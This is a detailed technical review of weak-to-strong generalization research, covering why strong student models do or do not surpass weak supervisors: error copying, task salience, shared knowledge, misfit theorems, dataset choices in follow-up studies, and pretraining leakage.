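On a yes-or-no task, a student can disagree with its supervisor in only two ways. If the supervisor was wrong, the student corrects a mistake. If the supervisor was right, the student makes a new one. The student's gain in accuracy over its supervisor is therefore

gain = share of items it corrects − share of items it spoils

A student outperforms its supervisor when it corrects more mistakes than it introduces. Suppose the supervisor is right on 70% of the items and the student disagrees with it on 16%. If the student corrects mistakes on 12% of the items and introduces them on 4%, its accuracy is 78%, but if it does each on 8%, its accuracy is still 70%. The main candidate explanations for why this balance varies across datasets are the kind of mistakes the supervisor makes, how well the strong model already represents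 the task, how much the two models' knowledge overlaps, and how far the student departs from the supervisor's labels.

### Mistakes that are easy or hard to copy

Burns and colleagues measured how often the student and supervisor gave the same answer on test items. A perfect student would agree with a supervisor that is 70% accurate on 70% of items, so agreement above that level means the student has copied some mistakes. With naive finetuning, agreement was often noticeably higher than the supervisor's accuracy in all three of the paper's settings. The confidence loss reduced this agreement, mostly because students copied fewer mistakes. In a few of the cases where the loss helped most, students matched the true answers more often than their supervisor's answers.

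Larger students copied fewer of the supervisor's mistakes than smaller ones did. This is surprising, because a larger model has more capacity to fit whatever labels it trains on. Burns and colleagues suggest that pretrained models have trouble learning the errors of smaller pretrained models, at least from limited data.

On the NLP tasks, larger students agreed less with their supervisors, which would help explain why PGR rose with student size. But lower agreement doesn't always bring a higher PGR. In chess, both agreement and PGR fell as students grew. A chess student that rejects its supervisor's move can still choose another bad one. That explanation doesn't apply to reward modeling, which has only two answers, yet agreement fell there too and PGR stayed low.

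To test the role of errors directly, the OpenAI team ran a controlled experiment on SciQ. They passed the questions through a mid-sized model and recorded its internal activations, a list of d numbers for each item. A supervisor was a linear probe that used only the first k numbers, while the student's probe used all d. The student could therefore copy its supervisor exactly by giving the remaining numbers a weight of zero. The team then compared three kinds of weak label:

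| Weak labels | Result for the student |
|---|---|
| Predictions of a probe that uses k numbers | Little improvement over the supervisor |
| True labels with random flips, at the same accuracy as the probe's labels | Much more accurate than the labels |
| Predictions of a probe that uses 300 numbers, with random flips added | About as accurate as that probe without the flips |

Random label errors do little lasting harm because they have no pattern for the student to learn. If 30% of the labels are flipped at random, the best prediction is 0.7 for a truly positive item and 0.3 for a truly negative one. Both are on the correct side of 0.5, so with enough data a student could approach 100% accuracy from labels that are only 70% accurate. If the wrong labels were instead all on the longest 30% of the texts, the student could learn to reverse its answer for long texts, which would fit the labels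 perfectly but give only 70% accuracy.

In the third row of the table, the student removed the supervisor's random errors but kept its systematic ones. Two datasets with equally accurate supervisors could therefore have very different PGRs if their errors are mostly random on one and mostly systematic on the other.

A second experiment extended the idea to other datasets. The team made several sets of labels for each one, all with the same accuracy as a real weak supervisor's labels, by starting from the true labels and flipping some of them:

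| Which labels are wrong | What the student must learn to copy the errors |
|---|---|
| Those the real weak supervisor gets wrong | The supervisor's own misunderstandings |
| A random selection | Nothing it could learn from the text |
| Those on the longest texts | To reverse its answer when a text is long |
| Those on the shortest texts | To reverse its answer when a text is short |
| Those on which the strong ceiling is least sure | To reverse its answer on doubtful items |
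| Those on which the strong ceiling is most confidently right | To reverse its answer on the clearest items |

Burns and colleagues report that results could "vary wildly" between these sets of labels, even though each had the same number of wrong labels. Students overfit much sooner when the errors were on the longest texts than when they came from a real supervisor. With random errors, students often kept improving throughout training. Because the paper anonymizes the datasets, readers can't connect the effect to particular tasks.

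The team also made it trivial for a student to copy its supervisor's labels, by adding a sentence to every item that stated whether the supervisor had labeled the answer correct. With naive finetuning, average PGR across tasks fell from about 0.2 on the original tasks to 0.002. With the confidence loss, it fell from about 0.8 to 0.046, with an error of 0.108, though the loss still produced a worthwhile gain on several tasks.

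This is strong evidence that ease of copying can determine PGR, because the questions, the models and the accuracy of the labels all stayed the same. It doesn't show that ease of copying explains the differences between the original datasets. Testing that would require measuring how easily the student can learn its supervisor's mistakes on each dataset, for example by training the strong model to predict, from the text alone, which items the supervisor will get wrong.

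### Tasks the strong model already represents

Burns and colleagues also suggest that weak labels work well when a task is "salient" to the strong model, meaning that the model already represents it clearly. For instance, a model trained on many film reviews probably already represents whether a review is favorable, so even poor labels might be enough to train it to classify sentiment.

The risk is that this explanation becomes circular. If the only evidence that a task is salient is that weak labels elicited it successfully, salience can't explain the success. Burns and colleagues themselves list a good definition of salience among the open questions. A fair test needs a measure that doesn't depend on the result of weak training, and their paper suggests several:

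- **Prompting.** How accurate is the strong model when it gets only an instruction or a few examples?
- **Linear probes.** How close does a probe on the unmodified model come to full finetuning, when both use true labels?
- **Amount of change.** How much does finetuning have to change the model before it does the task well?

Suppose the strong ceiling is 90% on two datasets, but the strong model scores 85% on one and 55% on the other with a simple prompt. If the weak supervisors are equally accurate and make similar kinds of mistakes, the salience explanation predicts a higher PGR on the first dataset. The OpenAI paper averages its prompting results over seven tasks, so they can't be used to test this prediction. Prompting is also an imperfect measure of salience, since a model that can do the task may still fail to follow the instruction.

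A better approach is to make a task more salient and see whether PGR rises, as the OpenAI team did in reward modeling. Before the usual training, they finetuned the models to predict the text of the conversations and responses, without labels showing which responses people had preferred. This raised PGR by roughly 10 to 20 points, even when the strong ceiling had the same extra training.

The result supports the salience explanation without circular reasoning, but some of the responses came from people or stronger models, so the student may have learned something new about good responses from the extra text. The experiment also used none of the 22 datasets, although Burns and colleagues note that the same step could be applied to any of the settings.

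### What students can learn from easy items

Weak models tend to be right on the easier items, so even a supervisor's correct labels may not be a representative sample of the task. The OpenAI team trained students only on easy items with true labels, which helps separate this problem from wrong labels.

The team rated each item's difficulty by the smallest model that answered it correctly, provided every larger model did too. If only the second-smallest of four models gets an item wrong, the third model sets the difficulty, because the smallest model's correct answer may have been luck.

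Students generally did worse without the harder items even though every label was right, so copied mistakes can't explain the drop. A dataset could therefore have a low PGR because the student learns a wrong rule from the wrong labels, or because the right labels cover too narrow a range of cases.

Many large models do well when trained on easy items alone. This fits the salience explanation, because a model that already represents a task may need only simple examples to recognize it. The same result would also occur if a dataset's easy and hard items required much the same skill. Shin and colleagues found that student models benefit from items with both an easy and a hard pattern, which may help them extend what they learn from easy cases to hard ones.

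### Knowledge that the two models don't share

*Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, by Shashwat Goel and colleagues, proposes that the supervisor contributes knowledge of its own, in addition to the hints and errors discussed so far. Two models with similar accuracy may be right about different things, and the student could gain more when its supervisor is right about things the student would get wrong.

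The study paired four weak models with three strong ones, for 12 pairs in total. The weak models were Gemma 2 2B, Qwen2.5 1.5B, Phi-2 and a small Llama 3.2 model. The paper's list of models gives the Llama model as the 1B version, but its results name the 3B version. The 3B version is more likely, because the researchers separately report dropping the 1B one. The strong models were Gemma 2 9B, Qwen2.5 7B and Llama 3.1 8B. Goel and colleagues used EleutherAI's code, trained with the confidence loss, and included 15 of the 22 datasets:

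| Type of task | Included | Left out |
|---|---|---|
| Reading comprehension | BoolQ, CosmosQA, DREAM, QuAIL, MultiRC | None |
| Everyday and temporal commonsense | Social IQa, MCTACO | HellaSwag, PIQA |
| Science and qualitative reasoning | SciQ, QuaRTz | OpenBookQA |
| Ethics | Utilitarianism | Justice, Deontology, Virtue |
| Inference, grammar, word sense and paraphrase | ANLI round 2, CoLA, WiC | PAWS |
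| Sentiment | SST-2, Twitter Sentiment | None |

The paper explains only one omission, that of HellaSwag, on which both weak and strong models often scored below 60%. Guo and Yang's models did much better on it, so the low scores may be due more to the setup than to the models' ability. OpenBookQA and the three omitted ethics datasets are probably the four that EleutherAI excluded as saturated. The omission of PIQA and PAWS has no obvious explanation.

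#### Similarity and gain

Goel and colleagues measured how similar the supervisor and student were before weak training, using a score they call CAPA. It compares how often two models agree with how often they would agree if their mistakes were unrelated:

similarity = (observed agreement − expected agreement) / (1 − expected agreement)

If two models are each right 80% of the time and their mistakes are unrelated, both are right on 64% of the items and both are wrong on 4%, so their expected agreement is 68%. If they actually agree on 84%, their similarity is (0.84 − 0.68) / (1 − 0.68), or 0.5. A score of 0 means that they agree no more than they would if their mistakes were unrelated. The full version of this measure uses the models' probabilities instead of their yes-or-no answers, but according to the paper, this added little on these tasks.

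Students gained less on tasks where the two models were more similar, with a correlation of −0.85. "Gain" here means the student's improvement over its own starting accuracy, not over its supervisor's. The researchers estimated the starting accuracy by training a new output layer on the strong model.

Some of the correlation could arise simply from the choice of starting point, because students that start with low accuracy have low similarity scores and a lot of room to improve. Suppose a student starts at 50%, no better than guessing, and its supervisor scores 90%. The student's guesses are unrelated to the supervisor's answers, so their similarity is 0. If the student then learns to copy the supervisor perfectly, it gains 40 points, but its PGR is 0.

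Goel and colleagues address part of this problem by controlling for the accuracy gap between the supervisor and the starting student, which weakens the correlation to −0.35. Going by the squared correlations, similarity accounts for about 72% of the variation in gain before the adjustment and 12% of the variation that remains after it.

The adjusted result is also less certain than its reported p-value of below .01 suggests. There were 180 training runs, but according to the paper, similarity depended mostly on the task rather than the model pair. The runs are therefore closer to 15 independent observations than 180. With 15 observations, an adjusted correlation of −0.35 would have a p-value of about .2, while the original −0.85 would still be significant.

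The researchers also dropped three weak models after finding that students' accuracy fell on some tasks where the supervisors were less accurate than the students were at the start. These cases would have been a useful test, since a student with a poor but very different supervisor should still be able to learn something from it. Without them, the correlation applies only to supervisors that were good enough to help.

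#### Where the student's correct answers come from

The study's average accuracies show how much room there was for improvement:

| Model | Average accuracy | Difference from the starting student |
|---|---|---|
| Strong student before weak training | 75.1% | |
| Weak supervisor | 79.2% | +4.1 points |
| Strong student after weak training | 82.5% | +7.4 points |
| Strong model trained on true labels | 86.3% | +11.2 points |
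| Either the supervisor or the true-label model is right | 89.2% | +14.1 points |

These averages give a PGR of (7.4 − 4.1) / (11.2 − 4.1), or about 46%. The last row is the study's proposed new ceiling, for a student that got right every example that either the supervisor or the true-label model got right.

Goel and colleagues divided the test items into four groups to find out whether students learned from their supervisors' distinct knowledge. The accuracies below are averages over all model pairs, and the group sizes follow from the averages above.

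| Supervisor | True-label model | Share of items | Accuracy of the weakly trained student |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right | Right | 76.3% | 97.2% |
| Wrong | Right | 10.0% | 71.9% |
| Right | Wrong | 2.9% | 42.2% |
| Wrong | Wrong | 10.8% | 12.2% |

The study attributes the 71.9% accuracy to elicitation, since the supervisor could not have supplied those answers. It attributes the 42.2% accuracy to knowledge passed on by the supervisor, since the strong model got those items wrong even after training on true labels. Elicitation has a larger effect overall because it applies to more items. It accounts for about 7 correct answers per 100 test items, compared with about 1 from the supervisor's knowledge, when each accuracy is multiplied by the size of its group.

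Even the smaller figure may be too high. The paper reports that around 10% of predictions changed when the models were trained on a different random half of the true-labeled data. If two such runs of the strong model each scored 86.3% and disagreed on 10% of the items, each would be right where the other was wrong on 5% of the items. The weak supervisor was right where the true-label model was wrong on only 2.9%. At least one of the two runs would be right on 91.3% of the items, which is higher than the proposed ceiling of 89.2%.

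The second run would correct 5 of the first run's 13.7 points of error, or 36%, without any help from a supervisor. A student accuracy of 42.2% is therefore weak evidence of transferred knowledge. A good control would be to test a second true-label model on the same four groups of items. If it also scored around 42% on the items that the first true-label model got wrong and the supervisor got right, we wouldn't need to assume that the supervisor had taught the student anything.

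The study found a clearer sign of the supervisor's influence on the items used to train the students. Students were right on 59% of the items that the supervisor got right and the true-label model got wrong, and on 56% of those where the reverse was true. But the students had trained on the supervisor's answers to those items, so this shows that they fitted their labels, not that they learned something they could apply elsewhere.

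### Misfit: how far the student departs from its labels

A mathematical explanation relates gain to misfit, the difference between the trained student's predictions and the weak labels. Charikar, Pabbaraju and Shiragur (2024), in *Quantifying the Gain in Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, proved that under certain conditions

student's error ≤ supervisor's error − misfit

Each model's error is the average squared difference between its predictions and the truth, and misfit is the average squared difference between the student's predictions and the supervisor's. The inequality means that the student's error is lower than the supervisor's by at least the misfit.

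For example, suppose there are only two inputs, with true values 3 and 0, and the supervisor predicts 0 and 4. The student can predict any value for the first input, but its internal representation forces it to predict 0 for the second. Its closest match to the supervisor's predictions is therefore 0 and 0.

| | First input | Second input | Mean squared difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Supervisor compared with truth | 0 and 3 | 4 and 0 | 12.5 |
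| Student compared with supervisor (misfit) | 0 and 0 | 0 and 4 | 8 |
| Student compared with truth | 0 and 3 | 0 and 0 | 4.5 |

The student's error equals the supervisor's error minus the misfit, which is the disagreement between the student's predictions and the supervisor's. Of the supervisor's two mistakes, the student reproduced only the one it could represent, as in OpenAI's experiment on SciQ.

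The theorem depends on four main assumptions:

1. The task is to predict a number, and training minimizes squared error.
2. The student's internal representation stays fixed, and training changes only the function applied to it.
3. The available functions form a convex set, which means that any weighted average of two of them is also available. Linear functions meet this condition.
4. One of these functions gives the true answer.

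The proof is geometric. Training finds the student, which is the function closest to the supervisor in the set of available functions. Because the set is convex, a small step from the student toward the truth stays inside it. That step can't lead closer to the supervisor, since the student is already the closest function in the set. The directions from the student to the supervisor and to the truth must therefore form an angle of at least 90 degrees. By the Pythagorean theorem, the squared distance from supervisor to truth is then at least the squared distance from supervisor to student plus the squared distance from student to truth.

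Charikar and colleagues also prove a version of the result for a strong model that can only approximate the truth and trains on limited data. This version adds error terms that shrink as the approximation improves and the number of examples grows. In their main experiments, on artificial data and on predicting the properties of molecules, gain and misfit were nearly equal.

Disagreement is beneficial only if the fourth assumption holds. When Charikar and colleagues swapped the models' roles, so that the better one supervised the worse one, misfit matched the accuracy the student lost. A large misfit is therefore a good sign only if there is already reason to think the student can represent the task better than its supervisor.

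The original theorem doesn't apply to the suite, where the tasks are yes-or-no questions and OpenAI finetuned whole models. *Relating Misfit to Gain in Weak-to-Strong Generalization Beyond the Squared Loss*, by Abhijeet Mulgund and Chirag Pabbaraju, extends it to classification. Misfit in this version is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, a measure of the difference between two probability distributions. If the student gives "yes" a probability of p and the supervisor gives it q, misfit on one item is

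p log(p / q) + (1 − p) log[(1 − p) / (1 − q)]

The new theorem requires the student to minimize this quantity during training. Ordinary cross-entropy training minimizes the divergence in the other direction, with p and q exchanged, so the theorem doesn't cover naive finetuning either. The theorem also guarantees only a lower cross-entropy loss, not a higher accuracy, because a student could reduce its loss by becoming less overconfident without changing any of its yes-or-no answers.

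Mulgund and Pabbaraju point out that if the student can reproduce its supervisor exactly, misfit is zero and the theorem doesn't guarantee any gain. On real datasets, they found that misfit was consistently larger than the gain, mainly because the strong models couldn't represent the true answers perfectly. Misfit is therefore useful for predicting which students will improve, but not for reliably estimating by how much on a particular dataset in the suite.

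### Where the explanations make different predictions

These explanations can all be partly right, and on many datasets they predict the same result. A supervisor with errors that are hard to copy will also leave a large misfit, for example. Experiments that change one factor at a time would distinguish them better than more correlations across datasets:

| Explanation | Experiment | Distinctive prediction |
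|---|---|---|
| Ease of copying | Keep the models, items and label accuracy the same, but change which labels are wrong | PGR falls when the errors follow a simple pattern |
| Salience | Keep the weak labels the same, but first train the student on unlabeled text from the task | PGR rises, although the supervisor hasn't changed |
| Unshared knowledge | Compare equally accurate supervisors whose mistakes overlap with the student's to different degrees | The less similar supervisor helps more, including on items that repeated true-label runs get wrong |
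| Misfit | Train the student as the theorem requires and measure the loss before and after | The loss falls by at least the misfit, whatever the type of task |

OpenAI's labels with errors on the longest texts are a particularly useful case because two of the explanations make opposite predictions about them. An untrained student's mistakes should not be concentrated on those texts, so its similarity to this artificial supervisor should be low, and the unshared-knowledge explanation therefore predicts a large gain. The ease-of-copying explanation predicts a small gain because text length is easy to detect. The rapid overfitting that Burns and colleagues observed favors ease of copying, but they measured PGR, while Goel and colleagues measured improvement from the student's starting accuracy. A direct test would have to report both, since a student that copied these labels perfectly would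 have a PGR of zero but could still be far more accurate than before training.

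## Which datasets did OpenAI's code include, and which do later studies keep or drop?

Many later studies use only one to four of the suite's datasets, often ones from the code that OpenAI published with its paper.

### What the code supports

Burns and colleagues link to the code on the first page of their paper. The code finetunes models of several sizes on true labels, then trains some of them on the predictions of others. In a notice at the top, Burns and colleagues warn that the code is "not well tested". They also give expected results for two datasets so users can check their own runs.

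OpenAI's code supports five datasets, three of which (BoolQ, SciQ and CosmosQA) are among the study's 22. It is unclear why OpenAI chose Amazon Polarity and Anthropic HH as the other two instead of datasets from its own list.

Amazon Polarity is a collection of several million product reviews, labeled using customers' star ratings. One or two stars count as negative and four or five as positive, and the dataset omits three-star reviews. An invented positive example is "Sturdy little lamp, and bright enough to read by." The task is much like that of SST-2, the suite's film-review dataset, but the texts are usually longer.

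### Why HH is awkward as a yes-or-no task

HH stands for "helpful and harmless". Anthropic created the dataset by having people chat with an AI assistant and choose between the two replies it offered. Some comparisons were about which reply was more helpful and others about which was less harmful. Each record contains two transcripts, normally identical up to the final reply, with one marked as preferred.

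The coin flip that OpenAI's code uses for multiple-choice questions can also turn each pair of transcripts in HH into a yes-or-no question. It picks one transcript at random, and the model has to judge whether it is the one that the person preferred.

Suppose a user asks how to get candle wax out of a tablecloth. One reply suggests freezing the cloth and scraping off the wax. The other gives the same advice and adds a tip for removing the stain, so the user prefers it. If the model receives only the first reply, the correct label is 0, even though nothing is wrong with the advice.

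Seeing only one reply limits accuracy even for a model that judges quality perfectly. If both replies in a pair are random draws from all possible replies, and people always prefer the better one, a model that sees a reply at the 90th percentile should label it as preferred and will be right 90% of the time. For a reply at the 50th percentile, it can only guess. Averaged over all percentiles, its accuracy is 75%, whereas a model that saw both replies would score 100%. If people chose the better reply only 70% of the time, these accuracies would fall to 60% and 70%.

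*Relating Misfit to Gain in Weak-to-Strong Generalization Beyond the Squared Loss* describes OpenAI's published HH results as "extremely noisy" in a footnote, and reports that no model seems to do better than random guessing. If the strong ceiling is also at chance, there is no gap to recover. Disagreement among the people who chose the replies may contribute to these results, and so may the conversion to a classification task, which removes the comparison that the labels are based on.

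### How HH came to be associated with the 22

In the footnote, Mulgund and Pabbaraju correctly describe the five datasets as those in OpenAI's code. But they attribute the noisy HH results to the OpenAI paper, although the plot they cite was published with the code. They also describe the NLP datasets they use, which include Amazon Polarity, as ones the paper originally considered. A reader could reasonably but mistakenly conclude that HH and Amazon Polarity are among the paper's 22 datasets.

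Mulgund and Pabbaraju also write that their accuracies on these datasets are lower than OpenAI's. OpenAI hid the dataset names in its paper, so any comparison by name has to rely on results from the code, which used different models and settings.

Loose labels for the datasets add to the confusion. Lang, Huang and Li (2025) describe their test data as "the OpenAI weak-to-strong NLP benchmarks" in the abstract of *Debate Helps Weak-to-Strong Generalization*. They later used nearly the same phrase for just three datasets. The OpenAI paper's separate reward-modeling experiments may also mislead readers, because they too involve human preferences between replies.

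### Four datasets and a test of misfit

Mulgund and Pabbaraju kept the other four datasets in the code to test their theory about misfit, the difference between a student's predictions and its supervisor's. GPT-2 was the supervisor, and the students were GPT-2-medium, GPT-2-large and GPT-2-XL. The researchers trained only the classification heads on top of these language models.

Mulgund and Pabbaraju's theorem requires a convex set of classifiers. Ordinary logistic regression heads don't form one, because the average of two logistic curves is generally not a logistic curve. They therefore had each student output a weighted average of 100 heads. With k heads, the theorem holds up to an error term whose bound is proportional to 1/√k, so the bound is ten times smaller with 100 heads than with one.

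Mulgund and Pabbaraju trained each student from 10 random starting points and averaged the results. On all four datasets, every student had a lower test loss than its supervisor. Larger students departed further from the weak labels and had lower losses. They report that accuracy didn't fall with student size on SciQ, CosmosQA or Amazon Polarity, but they don't say this about BoolQ.

The results fit their theory, but the students differed in ability as well as in misfit. A larger model would probably have a lower loss anyway, so the trend doesn't show that departing from the weak labels caused the improvement. In a more informative check, the researchers scored the models against the predictions of the best strong model trained on true labels, instead of against the true labels, and gain and misfit matched more closely. This supports their view that the original mismatch arose largely because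 the students couldn't represent the true answers exactly.

HH would have been a hard test of that requirement, since even models trained on its true labels apparently did no better than guessing. Leaving it out is defensible, because a dataset that no model can learn is unlikely to show a clear trend. But without it, the four datasets don't cover the conditions in which the theory should work worst.

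### How much the choice of dataset matters

*Selective Weak-to-Strong Generalization* gives separate results for the three datasets that are in both the code and the suite. Lang, Huang and Li used OpenAI's code and default settings, sampled at most 20,000 items per dataset, and split them evenly between supervisor and student. The student was Qwen-14B, and its supervisor was either GPT-2 or Qwen-1.8B.

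Their method, selective training, avoids weak labels when the student probably doesn't need them:

1. They train the strong model to estimate the probability that it knows the answer to a question. This requires true labels from another dataset, such as ARC or WinoGrande.
2. If the estimate is above 0.8, the student trains on its own answer.
3. Otherwise, the student trains on a blend of the weak label, with a weight of 90%, and an average of the labels on similar items, with a weight of 10%. For example, a weak label of 0.6 and an average of 0.2 would give a training label of 0.56.

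The table shows the resulting PGRs. The means are simple averages of the three datasets.

| Supervisor | Training method | SciQ | BoolQ | CosmosQA | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | Naive finetuning | 46.0% | 3.9% | 21.4% | 23.8% |
| GPT-2 | Confidence loss | 61.0% | −10.8% | 27.5% | 25.9% |
| GPT-2 | Selective training | 64.8% | 14.9% | 35.2% | 38.3% |
| Qwen-1.8B | Naive finetuning | 44.8% | 17.6% | 21.2% | 27.8% |
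| Qwen-1.8B | Confidence loss | 59.4% | 32.8% | 20.9% | 37.7% |
| Qwen-1.8B | Selective training | 70.8% | 40.7% | 44.6% | 52.0% |

The confidence loss raises PGR by about 15 points on SciQ with either supervisor, but lowers it by about 15 points on BoolQ with the GPT-2 supervisor. With GPT-2, the mean over all three datasets barely changes, so a study's conclusion about the loss depends almost entirely on which datasets it includes.

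The BoolQ result may reflect the data more than the loss. In the code's unbalanced version, about 62% of the test answers are "yes", so a model that always answers "yes" would score about 62%. The GPT-2 supervisor scored 64.9%, only three points higher, and the student trained with the confidence loss scored 62.2%. The student may have learned little from its supervisor except that "yes" is the more common answer.

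Selective training had the highest PGR in all six comparisons, including against four other methods not shown in the table, but some of its leads were small. With the Qwen-1.8B supervisor, it scored 90.6% on SciQ and the best competing method scored 89.6%, a difference of 10 questions if the test set was SciQ's standard 1,000. On BoolQ it led by 83.39% to 83.33%, about two questions out of 3,270. On CosmosQA it led by 0.9 points, and this lead seems to depend on the estimates of what the student knows. Without them, PGR fell from 44.6% to 21.1%, about the same as for naive finetuning.

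### Studies that rely on SciQ

SciQ is the most common choice in small studies. Sang, Wang and colleagues used it as their only dataset in *Improving Weak-to-Strong Generalization with Scalable Oversight and Ensemble Learning* (2024), which they describe as exploratory. They tried to improve the weak labels by combining several supervisors into an ensemble, having AI systems debate the answers, and having a strong model assist the supervisor. They used GPT-2 models for the ensemble experiments because ensembles require a lot of training.

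One way to build an ensemble is bagging, which trains each supervisor on a different random sample of the data and combines their predictions. The table shows accuracies before and after bagging:

| Supervisor | Supervisor's accuracy | GPT-2-medium student | GPT-2-large student | GPT-2-XL student |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One GPT-2-small | 66.1% | 65.9% | 67.6% | 68.2% |
| 17 GPT-2-smalls | 68.9% | 67.8% | 68.8% | 68.2% |
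| One GPT-2-medium | 69.4% | Not tested | 71.7% | 73.0% |
| Seven GPT-2-mediums | 71.4% | Not tested | 72.7% | 73.8% |

The ensemble of 17 small models was 2.8 points more accurate than a single one, but the largest student didn't improve. None of the three students outperformed the ensemble that trained it. Sang and colleagues suggest that the capability gap between supervisor and student may have been too wide.

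Boosting was less successful. It trains supervisors one after another, each trained to correct the mistakes of those before it. In one version, the third supervisor scored 52%, barely above chance.

The boosting experiments also show how uncertain these comparisons are. Their baseline was again a single GPT-2-small, but it scored 68.5% instead of 66.1%, a 2.4-point difference that is almost as large as the improvement from bagging. The difference may come from variation in training, since the study reports using the same setup. With 2,000 test items, each accuracy has a standard error of about one point.

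*EnsemW2S* (2025) also combines weak supervisors. It uses SciQ for its yes-or-no task and ARC for a separate task in which models generate answers. PGR exceeded 100% when GPT-2-medium supervised GPT-2-large, but when GPT-2 supervised GPT-2-XL or larger models, the students didn't improve even though the weak labels did. That lack of improvement agrees with what Sang and colleagues found for their largest student. Both studies used SciQ and GPT-2 models, so the pattern may not hold for other kinds of task.

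*Bayesian WeakS-to-Strong from Text Classification to Generation* developed a method for combining three supervisors on SciQ, then repeated the experiment on CosmosQA. This tested whether the method still worked when the supervisors were worse and more uneven in quality. Both the supervisors and the strong model were less accurate on CosmosQA, and the supervisors' accuracy fell further. Two simpler ways of combining the supervisors did not beat the best student with a single supervisor there, but the Bayesian method clearly did.

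### The same datasets in a different format

Some studies keep datasets from the suite but don't turn them into yes-or-no tasks. In *Trust Functions*, Uzunoğlu, Zhang and Khashabi (2026) use SciQ, OpenBookQA, Social IQa and two versions of ARC as multiple-choice tests. They train a small neural network to estimate, from the supervisor's internal activations, whether each of the supervisor's answers is correct. The student then trains only on the answers the network rates most likely to be correct. The network learns from true labels on MMLU, a test covering 57 subjects, so the method needs no true labels from the five target datasets.

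Uzunoğlu and colleagues report "recovery", which looks like PGR but has a different starting point:

recovery = (student after training − student before training) / (ceiling − student before training)

The choice of measure can greatly change how a result looks. OLMo2-13B, supervised by OLMo2-1B, had the following average accuracies over the five datasets. The PGRs are calculated from these accuracies, with the supervisor's 43.1% as the starting point.

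| OLMo2-13B student | Accuracy | Recovery | PGR |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 73.8% | 0% | 81% |
| Trained on randomly selected weak labels | 74.7% | 12% | 83% |
| Trained on the most trusted weak labels | 80.9% | 96% | 99% |
| Trained on true labels | 81.2% | 100% | 100% |

The untrained student already has a PGR of 81% because it is so much better at these tests than its supervisor. Recovery measures what the training added, and here the random weak labels added very little. The trusted labels worked far better. In five of the eight combinations of supervisor and student, students trained on trusted labels were statistically indistinguishable from those trained on true labels. They were better in one combination and worse in two.

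Guo and Yang also kept the multiple-choice format for their classification tasks. Of the four "popular" benchmarks they chose, only HellaSwag is in OpenAI's suite. The others were MMLU, the commonsense part of ETHICS, and GSM8K, where the model had to write out its answer and reasoning.

### How the reasons for dropping datasets can mislead

Dropping HH as noisy makes average results steadier, but it also removes the only dataset in the code that involves judging an assistant's replies. OpenAI's student models recovered little of the performance gap on its private version of that task. A new method tested only on the other four datasets, which cover question answering and sentiment, may look more broadly effective than it is. Researchers might also call a dataset noisy because their method did badly on it. Mulgund and Pabbaraju had a better basis for their decision, since they relied on results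 OpenAI had already published.

Dropping saturated datasets, as EleutherAI did with four, is reasonable when the measure is PGR, but whether a dataset is saturated depends on the models and how the data is prepared. In experiments by Uzunoğlu and colleagues, Qwen3-0.6B averaged only 61.9% on five datasets including OpenBookQA, even after training on true labels, which makes it less likely that OpenBookQA is simply too easy for small models. As models improve, dropping saturated datasets will also tend to leave those with difficult questions or bad labels, so averages from different years will cover different kinds of task.

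Limited computing power leads researchers to use small models, few datasets or few repeated runs. Small models are especially a problem when testing a new method against the confidence loss, which OpenAI found most useful for its largest students. The new method could win at GPT-2 scale and still lose with larger students. With few datasets, luck could also plausibly explain a method's success. If a new method were no better than an old one and each dataset were an independent coin flip, it would win on all three of three datasets one time in eight. The chance of winning on every dataset falls below 5% only with five or more datasets.

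Ready-made code makes studies easier to compare, but concentrates them on the same few tasks. BoolQ, SciQ and CosmosQA all involve answering questions, so researchers who develop a method on them may never test it on ethics, grammar or paraphrase. If they adjust the method and report results on the same three datasets, they also lose the protection that OpenAI had from its 14 held-out datasets. Studies that share code can also share its faults. Every study that uses OpenAI's original version of CosmosQA has the same problem with "none of the above", so agreement between those studies would not reveal it.

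The table below lists the choices made in each study. An asterisk marks a dataset outside the suite.

| Study | Datasets kept | Datasets dropped | Reason or description given |
|---|---|---|---|
| EleutherAI | 18 from the suite and two others* | OpenBookQA and three parts of ETHICS | All models nearly perfect |
| *Relating Misfit to Gain* | BoolQ, SciQ, CosmosQA, Amazon Polarity* | HH* and 19 from the suite | HH results "extremely noisy"; none for the others |
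| *Selective Weak-to-Strong Generalization* | BoolQ, SciQ, CosmosQA | HH*, Amazon Polarity* and 19 from the suite | Follows OpenAI's evaluation protocol |
| Sang and colleagues | SciQ | The other 21 | Exploratory study with SciQ as an example |
| *EnsemW2S* | SciQ, ARC* | The other 21 | SciQ for classification, ARC for generation |
| *Bayesian WeakS-to-Strong* | SciQ, CosmosQA | The other 20 | CosmosQA added to check that the method generalizes |
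| Guo and Yang | HellaSwag, MMLU*, GSM8K*, ETHICS commonsense* | The other 21 | "Popular" benchmarks |
| Uzunoğlu and colleagues | SciQ, OpenBookQA, Social IQa, ARC* | The other 19 | Multiple-choice tests of world knowledge |

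## What can results on this suite show about supervising stronger models?

In OpenAI's experiments, a small model stands in for people and a large one for a superhuman system. Results on the 22 datasets apply to people supervising superhuman systems only as far as the two situations are alike. Burns and colleagues expect two differences to make their results too optimistic: their strong models had read a lot of human writing about the tasks and weren't very good at copying a small model's errors. Other researchers have objected to the tasks themselves and tried different ones.

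### Pretraining leakage

The GPT-4 family's pretraining text probably included questions like those in SciQ, so a large model may have seen people do the task well before it received any weak labels. A model couldn't learn superhuman abilities from human-written text in this way, because nobody would have written the answers down. It might develop them through reinforcement learning, and such abilities could be harder to bring out.

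In the simplest form of leakage, a model has memorized some of the test questions. This raises the scores of both the student and the strong ceiling, but the effect doesn't cancel out of PGR. In the invented case below, the strong model has memorized a fifth of the test and the small supervisor has memorized none.

| Test questions | Weak | Student | Ceiling | PGR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| New (80% of the test) | 60% | 66% | 80% | 30% |
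| Memorized (20% of the test) | 60% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| All | 60% | 72.8% | 84% | 53% |

Readers can't correct the published medians for this effect without knowing how many questions in each dataset the models had already seen. Looser forms of leakage, such as forum posts that discuss similar questions in different words, would be hard to count even with access to the pretraining data.

The team answered the objection with an image experiment in which the strong models had been pretrained without any labels. The supervisor was AlexNet, an image classifier from 2012, and the students were DINO models. AlexNet labeled photographs from ImageNet, a standard collection sorted into 1,000 categories. The team then trained a linear probe on DINO's frozen activations, using 40,000 of these photographs, and tested it on another 10,000.

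| Strong model | AlexNet supervisor | Student | Ceiling | PGR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DINO ResNet-50 | 56.6% | 60.7% | 63.7% | 57.8% |
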